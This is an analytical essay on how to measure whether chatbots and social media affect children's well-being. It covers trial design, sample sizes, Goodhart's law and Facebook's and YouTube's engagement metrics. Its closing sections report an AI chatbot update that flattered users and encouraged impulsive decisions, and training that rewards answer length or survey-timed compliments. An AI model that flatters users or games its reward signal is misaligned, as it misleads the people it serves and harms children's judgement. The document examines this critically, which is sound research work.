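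Companies often don't know which of their users are children, because many children give a false age. ABC News' *Ex-Meta engineer says Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach on kids* (2026) reports Béjar's testimony that the company took this approach to children under 13. If 11-year-olds appear in the logs as adults, a study of "users aged 13 to 17" will leave them out, and an analysis of adults will wrongly include them. The settlement requires Meta to detect users under 18 and remove those under 13, which should improve the data but will also mean collecting more evidence about everyone's age.

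Shared accounts create a similar error. When two brothers use one tablet, the log may combine the older one's late-night chats with the younger one's homework, and the younger one's questionnaire will be matched to behaviour that is mostly his brother's. Errors like these usually weaken correlations, so a low correlation may partly reflect bad matching. Huang and colleagues describe the opposite problem in hospitals, where researchers see most children once and anonymise the records, so visits cannot be linked. Better linking would make the data more useful, but it would also make the children easier to identify.

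Classifiers that read conversations raise the most serious privacy problem. Phang and colleagues used software to classify platform conversations without any person reading them, kept only categories such as "loneliness", and did not store the text. But they linked those categories to internal user identifiers to follow people over time, and a record that a particular 14-year-old is probably lonely is sensitive even without the messages. Stray and colleagues note that respect for privacy suggests a platform should not try to infer whether a user has a disease, yet early information might help that user. They ask whether a recommender that can infer an eating disorder should withhold dieting videos from someone who wants to watch them.

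Children may also change what they write if they know software is checking their messages for distress. A girl who fears a sad message will prompt a call to her parents might stop writing them, or move to a chatbot that doesn't check. In both cases, the company would record a lower distress rate and lose the conversations in which she was most likely to ask for help.

For monitoring, a company can avoid much of this by surveying a random sample, limiting the linked data to what the question requires and reporting only group results. A system that alerts adults about individual children has to identify the child, so it needs a stronger justification, including evidence that the help it triggers benefits flagged children enough to outweigh the harm from false alarms.

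## Can a change in well-being be traced to one product?

Suppose a company surveys a random sample of its teenage users every spring, and their average life satisfaction falls from 7.1 to 6.9 in the year it releases a new chatbot. The chatbot may have caused the drop, but so may harder exams, parents losing their jobs or a change in who uses the product. If many unhappy teenagers joined that year, the average would fall even if nobody felt worse.

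Children's well-being differs between families by much more than a chatbot is likely to change it in the average child. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey by Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab of 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Those who had comfortable family finances, always felt safe at home and got on well with their main caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a ten-point scale than those in the opposite circumstances. If young people from the worst-off group replaced 3 per cent of a company's users, all from the best-off group, the average rating would fall by 0.1 points, the same as if a chatbot had lowered every user's rating by 0.1 points.

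### Loneliness and AI friends

Differences between users and non-users are also hard to interpret in the Gallup survey. A third of the respondents had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The researchers said they could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects people's social lives or whether other circumstances explain the link.

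A large gap in loneliness between users and non-users can appear even if AI friends have no effect. In an imaginary group of 100 teenagers, 20 are lonely, and an AI friend appeals to 13 of them and to 20 of the other 80. Of the 33 users, 13 are lonely, or 39 per cent, compared with 7 of the 67 non-users, or 10 per cent. If the AI friend then cured the loneliness of three users, it would still look harmful, because 30 per cent of users would be lonely, about three times the rate among non-users.

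There is evidence that this kind of selection happens. *I am here for you* (2025) found that chatbots with a warm, relational style appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. Neugnot-Cerioli describes this group as teenagers with poorer relationships with friends and family, and more stress and anxiety. One would expect these teenagers to be lonelier than other teenagers a year later, whether or not they used a chatbot.

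Following the same people over time helps, but doesn't solve the problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later. It reports that sustained AI companionship predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The first survey measured well-being, so the researchers could check whether companionship came before the decline. They could not rule out that something else caused both, such as a move to a new town that left someone with fewer friends and more time for Character.AI.

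Only 439 people, or 37 per cent, answered the second survey. The researchers applied a Heckman correction, which models who returns and adjusts the results, but any such correction relies on assumptions about the people who did not return. The results were similar when the researchers excluded the 108 returning participants who had stopped using chatbots.

Children also use several products at once. In *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, a 100-day diary study, adolescents reported their time on each of their three most-used social media platforms and rated their happiness that day from 0 to 100. Even data this detailed can't easily isolate one platform's effect. A girl who spends an extra hour on one app takes that hour from another app, sleep or time with friends, so the app's apparent effect partly depends on what that hour replaced.

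### Comparisons that can isolate an effect

The most reliable way to trace a change in well-being to one product is to assign access at random. If a company randomly gives half of 10,000 consenting teenagers access to a new chatbot, the two halves will have about the same number of lonely children, strict parents and upcoming exams. If well-being in the two halves later differs by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from being given access. Developers already test features this way, usually to see which version people use more, and they could add a well-being scale to the same experiments.

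Randomising a feature answers a narrower question than randomising access to the product. A trial that gives some children a chatbot with memory and others the same chatbot without memory can show whether memory helps, but not whether the chatbot is good for them, because every child in the trial has one.

For a product that anyone can download, a company can't keep the comparison group away from it. It can use an encouragement design instead, which randomises an invitation, a reminder or a free subscription. Some people will ignore the invitation and others will use the product without one, so the analyst divides the difference in well-being by the difference in use:

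effect of use = difference in well-being / difference in share using

If 50 per cent of the invited teenagers use a homework tutor, compared with 20 per cent of the others, and the invited group scores 0.03 standard deviations higher on well-being, the estimated effect of using the tutor is 0.03/0.30, or 0.10 standard deviations. This calculation assumes that the invitation affects well-being only by changing use, and that it discourages nobody from using the tutor. The result applies only to teenagers who use the tutor because of the invitation, and they may differ from those who would have used it anyway.

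In a staggered launch, a company releases a product, such as a chatbot, in some places before others. If average life satisfaction falls from 7.2 to 7.0 where the chatbot is available and from 7.1 to 7.0 where it isn't, the estimated effect is −0.2 − (−0.1) = −0.1 points. This calculation removes the effect of anything that influences both places equally, such as winter, but not the effect of a school closure in only one of them. Randomizing the launch order across many places makes such local events less likely to distort the result.

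Local differences remain a serious problem when a study covers few places. *Digital media balance and mental health* (Guath, Nutley and Thorell, 2026) evaluated a Swedish school programme that taught pupils aged 13 to 15 about digital habits and mental health. It compared 557 pupils in six schools with 193 in two others, using scales that included the ten-question KIDSCREEN. Distress fell relative to the comparison schools. But the researchers didn't assign schools at random, and with only two comparison schools, an unpopular head teacher at one of them could account for part of the difference. The comparison schools then started the programme too, so the one-year follow-up had no comparison group.

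### Australia's minimum age

Governments sometimes create a comparison unintentionally. Since December 2025, Australian law has required major social media platforms to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. A teenager who is 15 years and 11 months old is otherwise much like one who has just turned 16. If the law works as intended, social media use should jump at the sixteenth birthday, and researchers can check whether well-being changes at the same point, using a method called regression discontinuity design.

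Researchers who surveyed Australian adolescents before and after the change found insufficient evidence of a jump in use at the age limit. Daily time on social media stayed about the same among 12- and 13-year-olds and among those over 16. It fell among 14- and 15-year-olds, from 3.40 to 3.13 on a scale of time categories. This was an early result, and enforcement may become stricter.

It also limits what anyone can learn about well-being. If 15-year-olds use social media about as much as 16-year-olds, an analyst can't tell from equal life satisfaction on both sides of the limit whether social media harms them. In the formula above, the analyst would be dividing by a number close to zero, so a tiny chance difference in well-being could produce an enormous estimated effect. Even with perfect enforcement, the analyst could measure only the combined effect of losing accounts on several platforms,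 in a country where most of a teenager's friends lost theirs too.

### Randomised trials of chatbots

One of the largest chatbot trials is the four-week OpenAI and MIT Media Lab experiment whose conversations Phang and colleagues classified. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its effects on well-being. The researchers randomly assigned the 981 adults to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three types of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice). Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

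On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less with other people. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because every participant used it. As Fang and colleagues acknowledge, holidays or the time of year could explain both.

People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people talked, so talking longer may not have caused these differences. A breakup in the second week, for example, might make someone both talk more and feel lonelier.

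The comparison between voice and text is stronger, though the main analysis weakens it by adjusting for time spent. The expressive voice led people to spend 6.16 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 4.35 minutes for text. Voice and text users who spent equally long with it are no longer a random split. People who type for ten minutes may be keener on the chatbot than people who speak for ten, because speaking may take less effort. To decide whether to add a voice, a company should compare everyone who received it with everyone who didn't, regardless of how long they used the chatbot.

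Two smaller trials included people who did not use a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, measured with the 20-question UCLA scale, or on social health and relationships. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 first-semester university students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI friend or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

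The student trial shows that a verdict on a product depends on what it is compared with. The chatbot looks harmless compared with writing a daily sentence in a journal, but worse than texting another lonely first-year student. A company that wants a favourable result can choose the weaker alternative, so a regulator should specify the comparison in advance, ideally based on what children would otherwise do with the time.

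These trials are weak evidence about 13-year-olds, who are still learning how to make friends. A chatbot that has no effect on an adult's friendships in three weeks could still interfere with that learning.

### What the RITEC games study compared

UNICEF studied children directly as part of the project behind RITEC-8. In the main trial, 255 children aged 8 to 12 in the United States, Chile and South Africa played tablet games in an after-school programme lasting six to 12 weeks. UNICEF's *Video games can have a positive impact on children* (2024) calls this trial "experimental research" and says the project as a whole convincingly demonstrates that play has a particularly positive impact when it responds to children's deep interests and needs.

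That conclusion requires a comparison, and UNICEF's accounts of the study mention no group of children who spent the same weeks without the games. If researchers only compared the children with themselves before the programme, any improvement could have come from the games, the company of other children or the attention of friendly adults. A child who joined during a bad week would probably feel better later anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Researchers could have ruled out most of these explanations with a second group at the same after-school club who drew or played football. If they had randomly assigned children to different games, they could also have shown which games worked better, but not whether the games worked better than football.

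The project's other two parts are better suited to showing how games might help. Researchers made 240 home visits to 50 children in four countries over 14 months, and recorded the heart rate, eye movements and facial expressions of 69 children in Australia while they played. This work can reveal that a game gives a child a rare sense of control, which a questionnaire might miss, but it can't show how much better off she is than she would have been without the game.

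The choice of games also limits the result. For the parts of the study done outside the home, UNICEF considered only age-appropriate, single-player games. The findings therefore suggest that children can have experiences relevant to well-being while playing suitable games, but they don't show that a particular game, let alone a chatbot, raises a child's score on a well-being scale.

### Trials that reduce screen use

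The best evidence that changing children's use of technology can change a validated score comes from Denmark. *Screen Media Use and Mental Health of Children and Adolescents* (Schmidt-Persson, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 89 families with 181 children aged 4 to 17. In 45 randomly assigned families, the children and at least one adult handed over their smartphones and tablets for two weeks and limited their other leisure screen time to three hours a week. The other 44 carried on as usual. Trackers on the devices and televisions showed that 97 per cent of the children in the first group complied well enough.

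Parents filled in the SDQ, a questionnaire on children's emotional and behavioural problems, before and after the intervention. Total difficulties, scored from 0 to 40, fell by 1.67 points more in the families that gave up their devices (95 per cent confidence interval 0.67 to 2.68). The effect size was 0.53, which is large for such a short intervention. Emotional and peer problems improved most, and parents also reported that their children became kinder and more helpful.

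Parents knew which group they were in, however, and had just put up with two weeks without their own phones. Some probably expected an improvement and so noticed one. The questionnaire covered the previous six months at the start but only two weeks at the end. This change applied to both groups, so it can't explain the difference by itself, but it gave parents a recent, memorable period to judge.

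The trial also changed more than the children's screen time. Their parents stayed off their phones, and an earlier analysis found that the children were active for 45 more minutes a day. Schmidt-Persson and colleagues had good reason to treat the whole family, because a child would struggle to give up a tablet while everyone else kept using theirs. But nobody can tell from the result whether the problem was YouTube, a game or parents distracted by their phones. The last families enrolled in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

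Trials of teenagers' social media use come closer to a product test. In *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, short prompts that appeared when teenagers opened an app reduced their daily social media use by more than a third. Well-being, life satisfaction and social connectedness did not decline. A company could add such a prompt to its own app, so this is useful evidence that teenagers can use social media less without lowering their well-being. Their scores would have to rise to show that less use makes them happier.

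Other studies are still at an early stage. *Innovations in Practice* is a pilot trial of a 21-day break from smartphones and social media with 82 British adolescents aged 13 to 18, mainly to see whether they would accept it. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had 309 families try a 15-minute daily limit, a night-time curfew or the removal of chosen apps for a month. Its report, *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), describes interviews before and after, which can show how a curfew works in a household but can't measure its average effect.

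The largest of the new trials is under way in Bradford, in northern England. It will include 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, some of whom will use an app that caps their daily social media time for six weeks, according to Yorkshire and Humber ARC's *World first trial to reduce teen social media use launches in Bradford*. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial*, lists the main outcome as anxiety, measured on an established 25-question scale. The University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* gives mid-summer 2027 as the target for completing the analysis.

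The Bradford researchers randomise whole school year groups instead of individual pupils. A girl who leaves a group chat on her own may miss invitations and feel worse, but if her whole year spends less time online, her friends may start meeting after school. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity*, the plan for a Danish trial that randomises groups of friends, makes the same argument. A trial that randomises individuals could therefore find that giving up an app hurts teenagers, even if a general reduction would help them. The same applies to chatbots: if only one child in a class has an AI friend, it may just be an unusual hobby, but if every child has an AI friend, there may be fewer children to play with at break.

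### How many children a trial needs

A trial can fail to find a real effect simply because it is too small. For two equal groups, the number of children needed in each is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect size, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of children needed. Noise in the questionnaire also raises this number. With a scale reliability of 0.7, the observed effect shrinks to √0.7, or 84 per cent, of its true size, so the number needed rises by a factor of 1/0.7.

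| True effect size | Children per group, perfect scale | Children per group, reliability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 560 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,240 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 8,970 |

By this formula, the student trial that UBC described, with about 99 people per group, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more. The trial by Guingrich and Graziano had about the same limit. A finding of no significant difference in such trials does not rule out smaller effects that would matter a great deal across millions of users.

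Small trials can also produce significant results that are hard to trust. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, voice users scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on loneliness than text users. If these are points on the four-point loneliness scale, where starting scores had a standard deviation of 0.77, the effect size is around 0.05. With about 327 people per mode, the formula gives a limit of 0.22. Even if participants' starting scores explained three quarters of the variation in their final scores, the limit would be about 0.11. The difference may be real, but a trial of this size isn't good evidence for an effect so small.

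An effect of 0.05 standard deviations is only half a point on KIDSCREEN. But if well-being is normally distributed and every child's score drops by that much, the share of children below the original threshold for the lowest tenth rises from 10 to 10.9 per cent. For a product with ten million young users, that means about 90,000 more children below that threshold.

Developers can reduce the number of children they need by measuring them before the trial as well as after. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first cuts the required sample by 49 per cent, from 8,970 children per group to about 4,570. The benefit shrinks as the trial gets longer, because early scores predict later ones less well.

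Several features of real trials bring the required sample size back up. If only 37 per cent of participants return, as in the Character.AI study, a company has to recruit about 24,200 children per group to keep 8,970, and those who return may still be unrepresentative. An encouragement design that raises use by 30 percentage points dilutes an effect of 0.05 to 0.015, so even with a perfect scale it needs nearly 70,000 children per group.

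Randomising whole year groups is costly too, since pupils in the same year resemble each other. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of participants in each year group and ICC is the share of variation that lies between year groups. With 4,000 pupils split evenly, a trial that randomised individuals could detect an effect of about 0.09. If it instead randomised year groups of 100 pupils and the ICC were 0.02, which is an invented but unremarkable figure, the limit would be about 0.15.

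The same arithmetic applies when a company wants to show that a new version does no harm. To rule out a drop in well-being of more than 0.05 standard deviations with the same levels of confidence, it needs 6,280 children per group, even if the true effect is zero. A regulator who accepted "no significant difference" as proof of safety would favour companies that ran very small trials, which are the least likely to detect a difference.

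### Harm that disappears in the average

UNICEF found that games affected children differently, and that those with important needs that weren't met elsewhere seemed to gain the most. The effects of chatbots may vary at least as much. A shy boy might use one to rehearse a conversation with a classmate and then have it, while another boy might use it to avoid the classmate.

Suppose a chatbot raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations for 90 per cent of children and lowers it by 0.5 for the rest. The average effect is 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.005, which no feasible trial could distinguish from zero. Tracking the share of children with low scores doesn't help much either. If the harmed children start out like everyone else, the share below the score that originally marked off the lowest tenth rises only from 10 to 10.4 per cent.

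Harm is much easier to detect if researchers know which children to study. An effect of 0.5 requires only 63 children per group on a scale with no measurement error, so a company that suspects its companion app harms socially anxious teenagers could test this by recruiting 126 of them. The Bradford researchers plan to examine pupils who already have high anxiety closely.

Evaluators need to choose which groups of children to compare in advance, because if a product does nothing, checking 20 groups will still turn up one significant effect by chance on average. Showing that two groups respond differently also takes many more children than showing an average effect. In a trial with equal numbers of girls and boys, detecting a difference of 0.05 between the effects on each requires about 25,000 children per arm. Schmidt-Persson and colleagues estimated larger benefits for boys and for children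 who had used screens most, but with 181 children, none of these differences was statistically significant.

Guingrich and Graziano scored answers in a way that keeps opposite effects from cancelling out. Participants rated how harmful or helpful the chatbot had been to their social life on a scale with 4 as the neutral point, and the researchers measured how far each answer was from 4 in either direction. Answers of 2 and 6 average out to no effect on the ordinary scale, but to an effect of 2 on this one. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects. The ratings are people's own judgements of cause and effect, so the method is more useful for deciding whom to study next than for measuring harm.

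### Effects that take years

Some of the most important possible effects build up slowly. If an AI companion gave children less practice at making friends and so lowered their well-being by 0.01 standard deviations a month, a one-month trial would need about 157,000 children per group to detect the effect. After three years the effect would be 0.36 standard deviations, and about 120 children per group would be enough, provided they all stayed in the trial.

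In a three-year trial that began today, children would drop out, the comparison group would find other chatbots, and the developer would replace the product several times. The results would describe a chatbot that no longer existed, although they might still apply to surviving features, such as memory or a humanlike voice.

Short trials can also exaggerate a product's effects. A new app may cheer children up for a fortnight because it is new, and families may enjoy two weeks without phones more than they would enjoy six months. Developers can partly deal with both problems by keeping a small random group of users on a version without the feature and surveying everyone for a year or more. This is most defensible when nobody knows whether the feature helps. If early results show clear harm, the company has to stop the trial, even if that leaves the long-term effect unknown.

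### What a product test could detect

The outcomes most worth testing before a release are those the product affects most directly, because they could plausibly change a lot within weeks. The table compares several outcomes using invented changes, and assumes that the company randomises individual children and that all of them finish the trial. The starting rate for sexual advances is the rate at which young teenagers reported receiving them on Instagram.

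| Outcome | Change to detect | Children per group |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep on school nights | 15 minutes, with a standard deviation of 60 | 250 |
| Unaided score on a maths topic | Effect size of 0.2 | 390 |
| Unwanted sexual advances in the past week | From 13 to 10 per cent | 1,770 |
| Life satisfaction, on a scale with reliability 0.7 | True effect size of 0.05 | 8,970 |
| Suicide within a year | From 6 to 6.6 per 100,000 | 27 million |

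A start-up with a few thousand young users could test a homework tutor's effect on maths, or a night-time limit's effect on sleep. A large platform could also test whether a change to its messaging rules reduces unwanted advances. It would need to ask the children, and to check that they weren't receiving the same messages on another app instead.

The largest companies can test whether a product affects children's life satisfaction, and it is worth doing, but most individual updates will have effects too small even for them to detect. They would do better to test a large difference, such as a companion with and without a humanlike personality, than two slightly different greetings. No company can run an adequate trial for suicide and other rare outcomes, so companies have to rely on testing the product's behaviour and investigating individual cases.

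Companies could also pool their results. Ten trials with about 900 children per group, all using the same well-being scale, would together have roughly the 8,970 per group needed to detect an effect of 0.05. The combined result would show the average effect of chatbots of that kind, but not whether a particular chatbot was better or worse than the rest.

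## What happens when a company optimises for the score?

A trial compares a few versions of a product and then ends, but a company optimising for the score keeps changing the product, and some of those changes can raise the score without helping children.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a discussion of monetary policy that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) attributes this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

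The American social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have been the first to argue that the more a society relies on a statistic to make decisions, the more pressure people are under to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it was meant to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law. Around 1970, for example, contractors in Texarkana taught children who had fallen behind at school, for a fee that depended on how much each pupil's test score improved. The contractors taught them the answers to questions from the final test.

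*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a proxy fails. The simplest is chance, because selecting the highest score also tends to select errors that raised it. The correlation between the proxy and the goal can also break down, either at extreme scores or because somebody acts on the proxy directly. Finally, people can game the measure on purpose.

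### Picking the best of 100

Suppose a company tests 100 versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the highest well-being score. Each score is the version's true effect plus noise, both normally distributed, and each accounts for half of the variance. One unit is the standard deviation of the true effects, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normally distributed scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives

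apparent gain = 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5

true gain = 3.5 / 2 ≈ 1.8

The true gain is half the apparent one because half of the variance is signal. The highest-scoring version is much worse than it looks, but still much better than a version chosen at random. If the company could see the true effects and choose by them, it would gain 2.5 units.

This kind of error is fairly easy to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends Bayesian reasoning, which here means halving the winner's score. But the company needs to know how much of the variance in the versions' scores is noise, and with well-being scales nearly all of it can be. Suppose the versions' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale where children's scores have a standard deviation of 1. The company would then need 2,500 children per version, or 250,000 in total, to reduce the noise to half of the variance. With 100 children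 per version, the winner would appear 0.26 standard deviations better than average but really be about 0.01 better.

### When more searching does harm

Chance error exaggerates progress without reversing it, as long as extreme errors are rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

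In the chatbot example, suppose each version has a 1 per cent chance of containing a trick, such as complimenting the child just before the survey question. A version with the trick scores 7 but has a true effect of −1. The other versions are as before.

| Versions tried | Winner's average score | Winner's average true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.0 | −1.0 |

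A company that tries ten versions helps children, but one that tries 1,000 almost certainly finds the trick, harms children and reports the best score. Neither correcting for chance nor running a second trial would reveal the harm.

A flawed proxy doesn't always lead to this result. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy is wrong by the same amount for every option, it still ranks them correctly. If a questionnaire made every child answer a point too high, the company would still pick the right chatbot. The danger comes from errors that only some versions of the chatbot can produce.

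Acting on a proxy can also break its link to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of how chatbots respond to training, gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more information, but a model can learn to write longer answers without adding information.

### How Facebook turned well-being into points

Facebook's attempt to build well-being into its feed is unusually well documented, because the company explained its reasons at the time and internal documents later became public. The attempt concerned users in general rather than children specifically.

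*Hard Questions* (Ginsberg and Burke, 2017), a summary of the evidence by two Facebook researchers, concluded that whether social media is bad for people depends on how they use it. In one experiment, students who spent ten minutes reading Facebook were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends there. In a study by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, people who exchanged more messages, comments and posts reported improvements in social support, depression and loneliness. The improvements were larger when people talked with close friends, and broadcasting status updates was not enough to produce them.

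The next month, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed the goal for product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) reconstructs how this goal entered the ranking. Facebook asked a panel of thousands of users to name the most meaningful content they had seen, on the platform or elsewhere. Engineers built a model that used a post's content and a user's past behaviour to predict whether seeing the post would lead to a meaningful interaction. The feed then placed posts with high predictions nearer the top.

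Facebook tracked its success with points. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports from internal documents that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction five, and a significant comment or message 30. Multipliers depended on whether the people were friends, strangers or members of the same group. None of the listed weights depended on whether people were nice to each other. Before multipliers, a holiday photo with 100 likes would earn 100 points, and a quarrel with ten significant comments would earn 300. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reports that, starting in 2017, the ranking algorithm counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes.

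These points were several steps away from well-being. Suppose well-being correlates at 0.6 with contact with friends, which correlates at 0.6 with interactions people call meaningful, which correlate at 0.6 with points. If each quantity depends only on the one before it, the correlation between points and well-being is 0.6³, or about 0.22, even before anyone tries to earn points.

Zuckerberg also told investors that Facebook had made changes that cut the time people spent on it by about 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day. Stray notes in Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* that this figure concerns Facebook's video product, not the News Feed, so it doesn't measure what the company lost by changing the feed. Facebook (2018) described the change as showing fewer viral videos, and had made it by the end of 2017. The reduction comes to about two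 minutes a day for each of 1.4 billion daily users. The number of daily users rose slightly over the same period, according to WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018). The figure shows that Facebook was willing to give up some viewing time, but not that anyone felt better as a result.

### What the internal documents showed

Hagey and Horwitz found that Facebook had a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared people would eventually leave. The new formula slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day. It also had some of the intended benefits, since users found content from close connections more meaningful. But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt their feeds had got worse.

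Publishers and political parties had noticed what the formula rewarded. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while articles about self-care and animals had trouble reaching people. His example was a BuzzFeed post about white people that drew 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of negative posts it published from 50 to 80 per cent. An outside report from 2019, summarised by Nieman Lab (2021), found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns.

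Comments may have been a reasonable sign of friendly contact while few people were trying to provoke them. Once comments determined whose posts got seen, publishers had a reason to provoke them, and the ranking could not distinguish an argument from a friendly conversation.

Facebook's own staff proposed fixes, including giving less weight to predicted reshares and comments further down a chain of sharing. This reduced false content in early tests, and in spring 2020 the company made the change for civic and health information. Zuckerberg resisted extending it. According to an internal memo, he was open to testing, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This meant Facebook could reject a fix because it lowered a score that was supposed to stand for well-being. *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* describes a similar case in which Facebook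 dropped a plan to demote posts that users considered "bad for the world", because people used Facebook less.

None of this proves that the formula made politics angrier. The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour, and a Facebook spokesman replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. According to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company also said that meaningful engagement with friends and family on its platform was better for well-being than the alternative. Facebook could have supported that claim with data, but Stray found no public evaluation of whether meaningful interactions increased, let alone whether people became less lonely or more satisfied with life. Stray also found no record that the company consulted users about the goal.

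### YouTube's satisfaction surveys

YouTube changed its target twice. Around 2011, Cristos Goodrow, later a vice president of engineering, argued that engineers should tune the new recommendation system to increase watch time rather than the number of videos people opened. He thought someone who watches seven minutes of a ten-minute video is happier than someone who watches all of a one-minute video. The company then set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day.

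This kind of optimisation can be thorough. According to Stray, engineers looked for changes that would add as little as 0.2 per cent to watch time, and in 2016 they found around 150. If each had added 0.2 per cent, together they would have raised watch time by 35 per cent. Engineers who look for gains this small will also find small ways to keep people watching longer than they meant to.

Starting in 2015, YouTube added user satisfaction as a second kind of target, asking users whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations. It had learned that longer viewing didn't always mean a positive experience. A technical paper from 2019 describes a ranking system with objectives for both engagement, such as clicks, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings.

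Satisfaction with a video is closer to well-being than watch time is, but a 13-year-old can love every video she watches until two in the morning and still be miserable at school the next day. Stray notes that YouTube has never publicly described its metric as a measure of well-being or explained why satisfaction would be a good proxy for it. As with Facebook, there are no published results.

In an earlier, more encouraging case, YouTube stopped recommending trashy, tabloid-style videos, and three weeks later watch time was down by half a percent. The company kept the policy anyway, and after three months watch time for the group had recovered and grown. Goodrow attributed this to people finding more satisfying things to watch. A team that judged the policy on a three-week test of watch time would have reversed it.

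### How approval training produces flattery

Chatbot developers optimise more directly. They train a second model to predict how people will rate answers, and adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted ratings. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this can go wrong. A chatbot has three possible answers, and the reward is 60 per cent real quality and 40 per cent a misleading feature. The example doesn't specify the feature, but it could be flattery.

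| Answer | How often the chatbot gives it before training | Quality | Misleading feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the reward looks useful because it ranks the two common answers correctly. But the third answer has the highest reward. If training makes the chatbot always give that answer, average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.40.

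In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, and began rolling it back three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the combined changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

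Later research suggests that users can't be relied on to object. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants on advice about personal conflicts. Flattering replies made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet people rated these replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. If teenagers respond in the same way, training a chatbot on their ratings would make it more popular with them but make them worse at settling arguments with friends.

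### A better mood and a worse day

Replacing the thumbs-up with a question about mood would not solve this. Suppose a companion app asks children at the end of each chat how they feel, from 0 to 10, and the developer keeps whichever version gets the higher answers. A 12-year-old has fallen out with her best friend. One version helps her work out what to say to the friend, which is uncomfortable, and she answers 5. The other tells her that the friend never deserved her and starts her favourite game, and she answers 7, so the developer keeps that version.

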